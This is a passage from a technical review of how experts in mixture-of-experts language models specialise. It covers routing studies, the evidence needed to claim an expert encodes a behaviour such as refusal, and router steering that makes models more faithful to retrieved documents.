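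Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections, but much less coherent than they would be if each covered a single subject. However, predicting exactly one cluster per expert is a strict version of the rival view, since a subject such as medicine could easily spread over several of the 50 clusters. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also make experts look more mixed, because it splits the code features between two experts that both respond to code.

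To test how well features predict the router's choices, Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each expert on about a million tokens and compared its predictions with those based on other information. The table gives F1 averaged over experts.

| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | GPT-OSS-20B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
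| Largest entries of the hidden state | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Vocabulary alone predicts much of the routing in OLMoE but far less in GPT-OSS-20B, so results from one model may not hold for the other. Results also vary by layer within GPT-OSS-20B. Features score only slightly higher than pairs of tokens in layer 4 (0.569 against 0.535), but their lead is much larger in layer 20 (0.789 against 0.411). Features score poorly in layer 16, at 0.439, where the autoencoder also reconstructs the hidden state least accurately.

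Prediction generally improves as the classifier uses more of the features active on a token. In layer 12, F1 rises from 0.185 with one feature to 0.730 with 128. Lasy and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but F1 would also rise if an expert responded to one broad subject that many related features describe. The clusters are better evidence of whether an expert responds to one broad subject.

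They also repeated the comparison of subjects that Jiang and colleagues had made for Mixtral, this time with GPT-OSS-20B and about ten million tokens from 16 subsets of The Pile. For each expert and subset $u$ they computed

$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

the subset's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. This equals domain specialisation divided by the expert's usual share, so it is directly comparable with the OLMoE results. Most values lay close to 1 in layers 4, 12 and 20, although a few experts had sharp peaks on GitHub or arXiv. For comparison, the OLMoE expert that takes almost every arXiv token would have a value of about 8. Lasy and colleagues did not run this test on OLMoE, so their result shows weak sorting by subject in one more model and leaves the OLMoE finding in place.

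A randomly picked expert in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B illustrates the hypothesis. It is described as running on words for injuries such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and the words "diode" and "resistor". If we examined only medical text, we might call it an injury expert.

### Groups of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, study groups of experts instead of single experts. They claim that a small "standing committee" in each layer receives much of the routing weight on every subject. They passed questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and sorted the subjects into nine domains. For each domain they ranked experts by average routing weight. They then took the experts that were in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, and from these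 chose the ones with the best trade-offs between a high rank and a stable one.

The committees had between one and five members. Four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5% of the routing weight, the highest share in any layer. In OLMoE the shares ranged from 14.5% to 44%. The top experts barely changed between domains. The overlap between two domains' sets of top experts (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.87 in all three models.

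These results are hard to reconcile with load balancing, which should prevent a few experts from handling such a large share of all text. They probably arose because Wang and colleagues normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:". If theirs did, the router received almost the same token each time, and vocabulary alone could explain why the same committee appeared regardless of subject.

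They tested whether the result depends on MMLU by applying the procedure to DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, but mostly with different members. Of the 28 members they list for web text, only 8 are also in the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one, but 8 is still few for a group that is supposed to be permanent. In OLMoE, changing the number of experts that run for each token also replaced most of the members.

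Wang and colleagues then blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they did not block equally busy experts outside the committee for comparison. The errors suggest general damage, because a model that had lost only its knowledge of the subject could still guess among the four options and get about a quarter right, far more than 3%.

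Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialization through Collaboration*, also look for groups, but reach a nearly opposite conclusion. They report that experts across all layers form groups with distinct functions, such as mathematical reasoning or processing syntax, and that specialisation arises from experts running together. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, show how to find such groups in the preprint *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*. Using Microsoft's Phi mixture-of-experts model and 2,812 questions in five subjects, they added up each expert's routing weights over all the tokens of each question. They then searched for a limited set of expert combinations that could together reproduce these totals.

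In that model, mathematics, physics and computer science used similar experts, while mathematics and law used less similar ones. But the method can group experts that have no effect on each other. If one expert responds to digits and another to equals signs, both will run often in mathematics questions, so the method will group them.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team recorded.

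| Work | Text recorded | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Passages where the expert changes the hidden state most | The expert's apparent task, and the tokens it receives and promotes |
| Lasy and colleagues | Tokens sent to the expert, and others for contrast | Features that lead the router to pick it |
| Wang and colleagues | Usually the last token of a question | Experts with the highest average weight |
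| Tang and colleagues | All tokens of a question, added up | Experts that run on the same questions |

The claims that an expert performs one task and that it responds to many unrelated features conflict less than they appear to. Gemini wrote each label from 20 passages in which the expert's effect was among the strongest, less than 0.1% of the passages that Herbst and colleagues processed. An OLMoE expert with an even share of the tokens would run on about 250,000 of the two million. It could have its largest effect on LaTeX brackets but run mostly on other tokens.

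Lasy and colleagues tested this directly by scoring descriptions on text that an expert ordinarily receives. Labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method averaged an F1 of 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on GPT-OSS-20B, and 19% of the OLMoE labels scored zero because they were too narrow. Descriptions based on 45 features per expert scored 0.602 on OLMoE and 0.492 on GPT-OSS-20B. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 0.8 because the tests differ in difficulty. A judge who accepted every passage would score 0.67 on the earlier test, where half of the passages are correct, but only 0.26 on the later one, where 15% are.

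Even the better descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained. On GPT-OSS-20B, the judge was wrong about more than half of the passages it accepted. The descriptions improve on a list of each expert's most frequent tokens by about 65%, or by 57% according to the conference abstract of *RouterInterp*.

The conflict over groups is more serious. A committee that serves every subject could exist alongside groups with separate functions, but neither result shows that it does. Until someone repeats the committee analysis over all tokens, we cannot tell how much of the committee result is due to the way the prompts end.

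### What each account predicts about behaviours

If experts perform narrow tasks, one might contribute to a behaviour by promoting particular words. For example, an expert in a late layer could raise the probability of "sorry" or "cannot" while receiving an ordinary mixture of tokens. We could easily miss this expert by counting how often each expert runs, but would find it by measuring which words it promotes. It would still be hard to distinguish from an expert that specialises in apologetic vocabulary.

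If experts serve many unrelated features, refusal could be one of dozens that a single expert handles. That expert would run more often in refusals, but they would be a tiny part of what it processes. Suppose it runs on 20% of tokens in refusals and 12% of all others, and that refusals make up one token in a thousand. Only about 0.17% of the tokens it processes would then come from refusals. Switching it off might weaken refusals, but would probably also affect its other uses, such as brand names or circuit diagrams. Lasy and colleagues apply this reasoning to the experts that Fayyaz and colleagues linked to refusal. On their reading, the finding shows that those experts take part in refusing, but not what else they do.

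A committee of experts that runs on nearly everything would run about as often during refusals as during other answers, so comparing those rates would reveal little. Blocking it would disrupt the rest of the model's output as well as refusals, so a drop in refusals would be poor evidence that the blocked experts specialise in refusing.

A behaviour could also depend on a combination of experts. Suppose two experts each run on half of the tokens in refusals and half of the tokens in other text, but always on the same tokens in refusals and never on the same tokens elsewhere. Counting how often each expert runs would show no difference, although looking at both together would separate refusals from other text perfectly.

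## What it would mean for an expert to encode a behaviour

Fayyaz and colleagues claim that experts encode more than subject matter and vocabulary. "Encode" could mean four things here, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, using refusal as the example.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The routing pattern tells us whether the model refuses | Correct predictions on new texts |
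| Control | Changing which experts run changes whether the model refuses | An intervention, with refusals counted before and after |
| Specificity | The intervention acts on refusal itself, and topic, wording or general damage does not explain the change | Matched pairs, random sets of experts, tests of other abilities |
| Production | The expert's own computation produces the refusal across prompts, wordings and languages | Measurements of what the expert adds to the hidden state, on varied prompts |

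Fayyaz and colleagues find experts by comparing how often each one runs in paired inputs that show opposite behaviours, which is evidence for prediction. They then switch those experts on or off while the model runs, which is evidence for control. Specificity and production need further tests, because an expert can satisfy any claim in the table without satisfying the next.

### Prediction

Being able to predict a behaviour from routing is weak evidence that an expert encodes it, because routing preserves most of the text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to reconstruct passages using only the experts that GPT-OSS-20B used for each token. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%. They estimate that the expert selections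 across all 24 layers carry at most 206 bits per token, while fewer than 18 bits are enough to identify a token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088.

If a network can recover the sentence "I can't help with that" from expert choices, another network can surely detect from the same choices that the sentence is a refusal. The same is true of almost anything a reader could notice in the text, such as its language or the number of commas. Predicting a behaviour from routing may therefore show only that the behaviour is visible in the words.

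Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, tested whether routing reflects more than vocabulary. They studied six functions that a passage of reasoning can have, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. They split 330 mathematical solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B into about 79,000 short segments and had GPT-5.5 label the function of each. A linear classifier that predicted these labels from the router's scores had an average F1 of 0.709 across the six functions, compared with 0.624 for one that used the tokens' initial vectors and 0.566 for one that used weighted word counts. The router's scores still gave 0.677 without the first five tokens of each segment, so the advantage does not come only from opening words such as "Wait".

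Router scores therefore carry information about a sentence's function, not just its words. But the router computes those scores from the hidden state, which carries the same information. For single tokens, scores from nine layers predicted the function as well as the full hidden state of the best layer (0.659 against 0.658). We would expect this if the router merely passed the information on, whether or not any expert used it. The labels are also uncertain, because one language model produced them and the team reports no comparison with human judgements.

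Predicting a behaviour from routing can be useful even if the experts do not cause that behaviour. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes a detector for models that process images and text. The detector takes the routing as input, without altering it, and its output is used to select a prompt for reviewing an answer.

### Control

An expert can be active every time a model refuses a request without affecting any of the refusals. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng found something similar when they suppressed the experts associated with checking earlier work in Qwen3-30B-A3B. On 100 mathematics problems, the model's solutions contained fewer expressions of doubt but as much re-checking as before, and they became 5% longer.

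Two other teams measured association and influence separately. *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain experts", identified by when they run, from "driver experts", identified by their causal effect on the model's predictions. Adjusting the weights of the driver experts raised accuracy by an average of 3.00% across three models, compared with 2.08% for the domain experts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) reports that the experts Mixtral used most distinctively on harmful prompts were not the ones whose gradients, which estimate how much a small change would alter the model's output, suggested the most influence. Mixtral used most experts on both harmful and harmless prompts.

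Even a successful intervention does not show that the blocked expert was responsible for the effect, because top-k routing selects another expert in its place. In the toy layer of the first section, experts 2 and 1 ran with weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If we block expert 2, expert 4 replaces it with a weight of 0.378, and the weight of expert 1 rises to 0.622. The output changes because expert 2 is removed, expert 4 is added and the weight of expert 1 more than doubles.

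The change then spreads to later layers, whose routers receive a different hidden state and may choose different experts. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) estimates how much this reselection contributes to the effect of replacing an expert. Including it made predictions of the edited model's output more accurate, and could change which combinations of experts appeared important. If blocking an expert in layer 10 reduces refusals, much of the drop might therefore come from the router in layer 20 choosing different experts.

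### Specificity

Suppose that blocking ten experts halves a model's refusals. The reason may be that the model can no longer recognise dangerous subjects, write the word "sorry", or write coherent sentences. Researchers must test these alternatives to show that the effect is specific, and the obvious first step is to compare the chosen experts with random ones. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng suppressed chosen experts in four models on four benchmarks, and the models wrote less in all 16 combinations. When they suppressed equally large random sets, the models wrote more in 14 of the 16. The shorter answers therefore depended on which experts were suppressed, and were not a general result of disturbing the router.

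Suppressing experts may cause general damage in the same models. Suppressing the experts associated with deriving results made Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions 52% longer, and suppressing them more strongly reduced its accuracy to 40%.

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports a specific effect in very small models that do arithmetic. Over five training runs, removing the expert that received most of the "+7" problems reduced accuracy on those problems by 0.38 on average, but on "+1" problems by only 0.06. Specialisation varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point, and on another arithmetic task routing had no relation to the input, so the paper treats the result as a tendency. The equivalent in a language model would be an expert whose removal greatly reduced refusals but left answers on the same subjects intact.

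Even when suppressing experts has a specific effect, we can still be wrong about what those experts do. All the sets that Wang, Fayyaz and Peng selected for shortening answers included suppressed planning experts, yet the models kept planning. To see what had changed, the team took 314 points that came after a first answer in solutions by a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6, and had the model continue from each point with and without the suppression. Normally, its next plan was as likely to start a new line of checking as to wrap up. With the experts suppressed, it was about six times as likely to wrap up. The suppression had a fairly precise effect on re-checking, but "planning experts" would be a misleading name because the model still plans when they are suppressed. The team says that the associations do not "establish what an expert causally controls".

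### Production

To show that an expert produces a behaviour, we have to look at what it returns, since the record of when it runs says nothing about its computation. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) offers a way to do this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of a mixture-of-experts layer. Let $w$ be the direction with which the autoencoder detects a feature and $b$ a constant. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts, the feature's value before the autoencoder's non-linear step splits exactly into one part for each expert:

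$$w \cdot \text{Output} + b = \sum_{i \in T} \tilde{p}_i \, \big(w \cdot \text{Expert}_i(h)\big) + b$$

In the toy layer, expert 1 returned (2, 0, −1) and expert 2 returned (0, 1, 1). For a feature with $w = (0, 1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, expert 2 contributes 0.731 × 2 = 1.462 and expert 1 contributes 0.269 × (−1) = −0.269, for a total of 1.193. Both experts ran, but expert 2 raised the feature and expert 1 lowered it. A shared expert would add another term to the sum, so this method can examine experts that routing counts miss. Applied to a language model, the method showed that the experts specialised in fine-grained features rather than subjects.

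This decomposition is only part of the evidence for production. Researchers would also have to show that the feature causes refusals, for example by changing it directly, and that the same expert supplies it when the request is in Hindi or the refusal contains no apology. Without testing such varied cases, researchers could mistake an expert that produces one kind of refusal sentence for one that produces refusal in general.

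Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that resemble one another or tokens that need the same processing. How likely we are to find experts that encode behaviours depends on the answer. If experts group tokens by processing, an expert for refusing would make sense even though harmful requests differ widely in subject. If they group tokens by resemblance, a refusal is likely to share experts with other text on its subject.

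### How a linear router can create the association by itself

The gap between prediction and production follows from the form of the router. Its score for expert $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is now the expert's row in the router's matrix. Suppose that, when the model is about to refuse, earlier layers add a component $r v$ to the hidden state, where $v$ is some direction and $r$ its strength. The score of expert $i$ then changes by $r \, (w_i \cdot v)$. The layer chooses experts by rank, so what matters is how much one score changes relative to another:

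$$\Delta (z_i - z_j) = r \, (w_i - w_j) \cdot v$$

Unless every row has the same dot product with $v$, some experts' router scores rise relative to others'. If this lifts an expert from just below the cut-off to above it, that expert starts to run when the model refuses. This calculation doesn't depend on what the experts compute, so routing would change in the same way even if all the experts were identical.

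An example with two experts, only one of which runs for each token, shows how strong the resulting association can be. The hidden state has two numbers, the first for a topic and the second for refusal. Expert A has the row (1, 0) and expert B has the row (0.9, 0.2).

| Topic | Refusal | Score of A | Score of B | Expert that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | B |
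| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | A |

When the topic has a strength of 1, B runs in every refusal and in no other answer. Its risk difference, the rate at which it runs in refusals minus the rate in other answers, is therefore 100 percentage points. But A and B may compute the same function. If they do, forcing A to run instead of B during refusals would change nothing, so B would predict refusals perfectly but have no control over them.

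In the last two rows, where the topic component is stronger, A runs whether or not the model refuses. B marks refusal perfectly on one set of prompts but is useless on the other, so an expert found with requests about one subject may not be linked to refusal on other subjects.

### Evidence from hidden-state geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, develop the linear argument into a general account of specialisation. They argue that experts appear to specialise because the model arranges its hidden states in a certain way, and the router follows that arrangement. For two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, they prove that

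$$\|W h_i - W h_j\| \le \|W \Pi\| \, \|\Pi (h_i - h_j)\| + \|W (I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the directions along which hidden states vary most. The first term is the router's sensitivity to those directions multiplied by the distance between the tokens along them. The second term covers the remaining directions and is small if most of the variation lies in the directions kept. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore receive similar scores.

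They checked this in the middle layers of five models, using all pairs of tokens in 16 passages of web text. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but sometimes pairs with different hidden states did too. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts, but these results contradict "necessary", since quite different hidden states can lead to the same experts.

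"Sufficient" also needs a qualification, because similar scores do not guarantee the same choice. In the example above, refusal moves the scores only from (1.0, 0.9) to (1.0, 1.1), which is enough to replace A with B. Another of their measurements suggests that such changes are common near the cut-off. When they reduced hidden states of 2,048 dimensions to the 1,200 directions with the most variation, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. A refusal component that accounts for little of the hidden state could plausibly decide such lower-ranked choices.

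Load balancing does not obviously prevent a router from choosing experts based on a behaviour such as refusal. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick model each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ varies. They show that a router trained only to balance its load must give every expert nearly the same score for $\mu$, so $\mu$ has little effect on which experts rank highest. The proof uses a simplified load-balancing penalty and assumes small scores but, consistent with the result, GPT-OSS-20B's routers respond only weakly to the direction of $\mu$ in deeper layers. Refusals are rare in training data, so a refusal component would belong mostly to $\xi_i$, which the router can still use.

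One study took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition problems and compared which experts each solution activated. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to different problems by the same writer. This is a reason not to read too much into differences between texts. If researchers compare refusals written by one model with answers written by another, they may find experts linked to the writer rather than to refusal.

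The results also depend on whether researchers record routing while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. In its later layers, GPT-OSS-20B used the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, but the routing for the two diverged once it began to write. Researchers who analyse only prompts could miss experts that matter in the answer, or attribute routing to the prompt when the model is preparing a standard opening.

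None of these experiments measures refusal or a comparable behaviour. They make it credible that an expert linked to a behaviour could be a by-product of the hidden state, but they don't show that any particular expert is.

### Why two experts are unlikely to be identical

The example assumed that A and B compute the same thing, but training makes this unlikely. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that when a token with hidden state $h$ goes to an expert, training adjusts the expert's router row and the rows of its input matrices along the direction of $h$, by different amounts. The router row and the input weights therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens. If B received refusals throughout training, its input weights would have adapted to them, and A's would not.

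In three trained models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a higher router score went with a stronger response from the expert's first layer of neurons. Ahrac and colleagues then removed the router's direction from the input of OLMoE's chosen experts while keeping the choice of experts and their weights fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, this harmed the model's predictions 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing other directions typically did. So an expert usually uses the information that led the router to pick it.

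Load balancing weakens the link, however. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they balanced their experts. The average cosine similarity between router rows (1 for vectors that point the same way) was about 0.6 with the usual penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The rows of A and B have a similarity of 0.98, so the example is an extreme case.

This evidence makes it more likely that an expert chosen during refusals uses the refusal component, but it doesn't show what for. The expert might use it to make the tone polite, or to predict that the answer will be short. The experiment measured the harm to next-token prediction in general, not to any specific behaviour.

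### Three hard cases

A hypothetical expert that only writes "I'm sorry" could run more often in refusals and so meet the prediction criterion, unless it receives an ordinary mixture of tokens, like the bracket expert that Herbst and colleagues found. If researchers measured refusals by counting apologies, blocking this expert would sharply reduce the count. Blocking it might also reduce real refusals, because a model that starts with an apology will probably go on to decline. But the expert should also run in "I'm sorry for your loss", and be idle when the model declines in Spanish or says only "No". It fails the production criterion because it specialises in a phrase that often leads into a refusal, and it fails the specificity criterion once researchers vary the wording.

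An expert might detect harmful subject matter while later layers determine whether the model refuses. For example, it might add a component meaning "poison" to the hidden state, which attention or another expert then combines with signs of the user's intent. Blocking this expert could reduce refusals of harmful requests without affecting grammar or arithmetic, so a check for general damage would not rule it out as a refusal expert. A better test compares two requests about poison, one that the model refuses and one about diagnosis that it answers. If the expert runs equally often in both and returns much the same vector, it specialises in a subject on which refusal depends. It is then part of the mechanism for refusing, but does not itself determine whether the model refuses. An expert that responded to harmful intent across many subjects would be harder to describe as specialising in subject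 matter, though detecting intent is still not the same as refusing.

In the remaining case, routing does not differ. The same expert runs on two requests but returns a vector that promotes refusal for only one. Suppose that expert A returns a zero vector when the refusal number is below 0.5 and a vector that promotes refusal when it is above. If A runs for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), its risk difference is zero, yet its output helps produce the refusal for (1, 1). An expert can therefore satisfy production even though its routing does not predict refusal. Blocking the expert would reveal its influence, but researchers who choose which experts to block by how often they run would miss it.

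Experts have ample room to behave in this way because they receive information that the router does not use. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a hidden state has 2,048 dimensions and each router has 128 rows, so the state can change along at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting any router score in that layer. The experts still receive those changes. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that routing changes less when a model's response changes than when the topic does. They also altered hidden states in ways that left the scores unchanged at the edited layers, and kept the scores fixed at certain later layers. Average accuracy across six models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%. Behaviour can therefore change substantially while much of the routing stays fixed. However, routing at the unprotected layers could still have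 shifted, and the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the experts rather than from attention.

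## Faithfulness to retrieved documents

Many applications give a language model documents to answer from, usually ones that a search system has retrieved for the question. The model may still answer from what it learned in training. Given a document that says Google developed the iPod, Qwen3-30B-A3B answers "Apple". Context faithfulness means answering "Google", because the document says so. Fayyaz and colleagues report that the model answers "Google" once they switch off some of its experts.

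Faithfulness to retrieved documents is useful for studying what experts specialise in, because a model can answer the same question about the same document faithfully or unfaithfully. The behaviour can therefore change while the subject matter and vocabulary stay fixed.

### Counting experts with and without a document

To build SteerMoE, Fayyaz and colleagues start from SQuAD, a collection of questions that people wrote about short Wikipedia passages containing the answers. They turn each question into two prompts, one with the passage followed by the question and one with only the question. They then record which experts run, counting only the question's tokens, which are the same in both prompts.

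For expert $i$ in layer $\ell$, the risk difference is

$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = \frac{A^{(1)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A^{(2)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(2)}}$$

Here $N^{(1)}$ is the number of question tokens across all prompts with a passage, and $A^{(1)}_{\ell,i}$ is the number of those tokens on which the expert runs. The terms marked (2) are the same counts for the prompts without a passage. Suppose the questions contain 10,000 tokens in total.

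| Expert | Tokens with the passage | Tokens without it | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 | 900 | +12 points |
| B | 800 | 1,700 | −9 points |
| C | 1 | 50 | −0.5 points |

Fayyaz and colleagues call experts like A "faithfulness-sensitive" and experts like B "parametric", because a model's memory is in its parameters. Expert C shows why they subtract the two rates instead of dividing them. It runs 50 times as often without the passage, so a ratio would rank it far above B, but it runs so rarely that a few stray tokens could account for the difference.

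Because the question tokens are identical, an expert that only responds to certain words will have a risk difference near zero. This control is a strength that many studies of expert specialisation lack. In GPT-OSS-20B, where even routing would activate each expert on 12.5% of tokens, the largest differences are roughly 20 percentage points in either direction.

### Switching experts on and off

To make a model more faithful, Fayyaz and colleagues switch on the experts with the most positive risk differences and switch off those with the most negative ones. They do this by editing the router's scores for every token while the model runs. They first convert the scores to logarithms of probabilities:

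$$s = \log \text{softmax}(z)$$

They then set the score of each expert $e$ that they want to switch on just above the highest score in the layer, and the score of each expert they want to switch off just below the lowest:

$$s_e \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \quad \text{(on)}, \qquad s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon \quad \text{(off)}$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is small, for example 0.01. Top-k routing then proceeds as usual with the edited scores. The logarithms are meant to put scores from different models and layers on a common scale, but they do not change the outcome, because the conversion subtracts the same number from every score in a layer and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

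The table applies the rule to the toy layer of the first section, where two of four experts run.

| Expert | Original score | Expert 3 switched on | Expert 2 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −3.51 |
| 3 | −3.50 | −0.49 | −3.50 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Experts that run, with weights | 2 (0.73), 1 (0.27) | 3 (0.50), 2 (0.50) | 1 (0.62), 4 (0.38) |

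Switching on an expert can be a large change. Expert 3 had a probability of 3% and would not have run, but now it supplies half of the output, and expert 1 no longer runs. Fayyaz and colleagues describe the change as minimal because an expert they switch on shares the output with others instead of supplying all of it.

They prefer switching experts off to switching them on, because most experts are idle on any given token. Switching one off therefore usually changes nothing, and if it would have run, the router can choose a similar expert instead. An expert that is switched on has to run on every token, even where it has no use. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text lost fluency much sooner as they switched more experts on than as they switched more off. In the faithfulness tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, they switched experts off but never on, so the results for those two models cover only the experts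 that run more often without a document.

### Accuracy before and after steering

Fayyaz and colleagues tested the steered models on five sets of questions with documents. Three come from FaithEval. In its Counterfactual set, someone has altered a fact in the document, and the faithful answer is the altered one. In Unanswerable, the sentence with the answer is missing, and the prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable". In Inconsistent, several documents give conflicting answers, and the model should point out the conflict. CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE are also counterfactual, and each MQuAKE item has only one false sentence before the question. MCTest, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, serves as a control.

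The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after steering, or of correct ones for MCTest.

| Model | Inconsistent | Unanswerable | Counterfactual | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
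| OLMoE | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

With steering, 25 of the 30 faithfulness scores rose, one stayed the same and four fell. The average gain over the six models was largest on MQuAKE, at 15 points, and smallest on Unanswerable, at 2.5. OLMoE already gave the document's answer to 97% of the MQuAKE questions, so steering could hardly have raised its score there.

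Mixtral has both the largest gain, 27 points on MQuAKE, and the largest loss, 21 points on Unanswerable. Steering may make the model more likely to take an answer from the document, which would help when the document contains a false answer and hurt when it contains none. Another possible explanation is that steering damages the model's performance in general, since Mixtral also lost seven points on the control. The control score changed by at most four points in the other models.

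### What 500 experts can specialise in

Fayyaz and colleagues switched off 500 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, or about 10 of the 128 in each layer. For MQuAKE, they also report how accuracy changed with the number of experts, and the results of choosing experts by log-odds ratio, the kind of measure that would favour expert C.

| Experts switched off | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
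| Chosen by risk difference | 81% | 86% | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Chosen by log-odds ratio | 81% | 84% | 84% | 82% | 78% |

Switching off the first hundred experts added five points, and switching off the second hundred added another seven, although the second hundred had weaker links to the behaviour. If a small group of experts specialised in recalling facts from memory, we would expect a large gain from the first hundred and little from the rest. The curve flattens later, but at 97% there is little left to gain, so we can't infer that experts ranked below 500 have no influence.

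"Specialised" can therefore mean only that several hundred experts run somewhat more often when there is no document. This is closer to the mild domain preferences described in earlier sections than to a part of the model dedicated to memory. Each of these experts presumably has other functions too, as Lasy and colleagues would predict, and we don't know which of them matters for the answer.

The share of experts switched off varies widely between models. Fayyaz and colleagues switched off 100 of 4,608 experts in GPT-OSS-120B (2%), 50 of 1,024 in OLMoE (5%) and 100 of 256 in Mixtral (39%). This left Mixtral's routers with an average of about five experts per layer to choose from, instead of eight. Mixtral's share seems too large to count as a group of experts that specialise in ignoring documents.

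They recommend trying several values for these numbers and choosing between them based on task performance and fluency. They don't mention using a separate set of questions for this choice, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

The second row of the table is a partial control, showing that switching off hundreds of experts does not by itself make Qwen3-30B-A3B more faithful. But many experts with high log-odds ratios rarely run, and switching off an idle expert does nothing. A stricter control would switch off random experts that run as often as the chosen ones. Fayyaz and colleagues compared their chosen experts with random ones only when testing safety.

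### Having a document and using it

The main objection to SteerMoE's account of faithfulness is that its paired prompts compare having a document with having none, whereas faithfulness means using a document rather than ignoring it. Fayyaz and colleagues recorded routing while the model read the question, before it answered, and did not check whether it answered from the passage when it had one.

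Adding a passage could change the routing of the question's tokens even if the model doesn't rely on the passage. The tokens now come later in the text, many repeat words that have already appeared, and attention has added information about the passage to their hidden states. An expert that responds to any of these changes would have a positive risk difference even if the model then answered from memory.

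The presence of a document also affects answers regardless of its content. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers placed unrelated text before questions that six language models could otherwise answer. In over 60% of cases, the models abandoned the answer they had learned. Comparing prompts with and without a passage would therefore capture both this disruption and anything specific to using evidence.

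The counterfactual benchmarks partly address the objection. Every question comes with a document both before and after steering, so a change in the score reflects whether the model follows the document. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rise from 81% to 97% on MQuAKE is evidence that steering controls this behaviour, even though Fayyaz and colleagues found the experts using the wrong contrast. It would be surprising for steering to have this effect in five of the six models if the risk differences had reflected only position or length.

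However, a model may give the document's answer more often either because it relies more on the document or because it has lost access to the fact it remembered. The second is a serious possibility here because most of the steering consists of switching off "parametric" experts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites evidence that feed-forward networks, which are the experts in these models, can overwrite information from the context with knowledge from training. Steering that removed such knowledge would score well on MQuAKE because the model would have only the false sentence to answer from.

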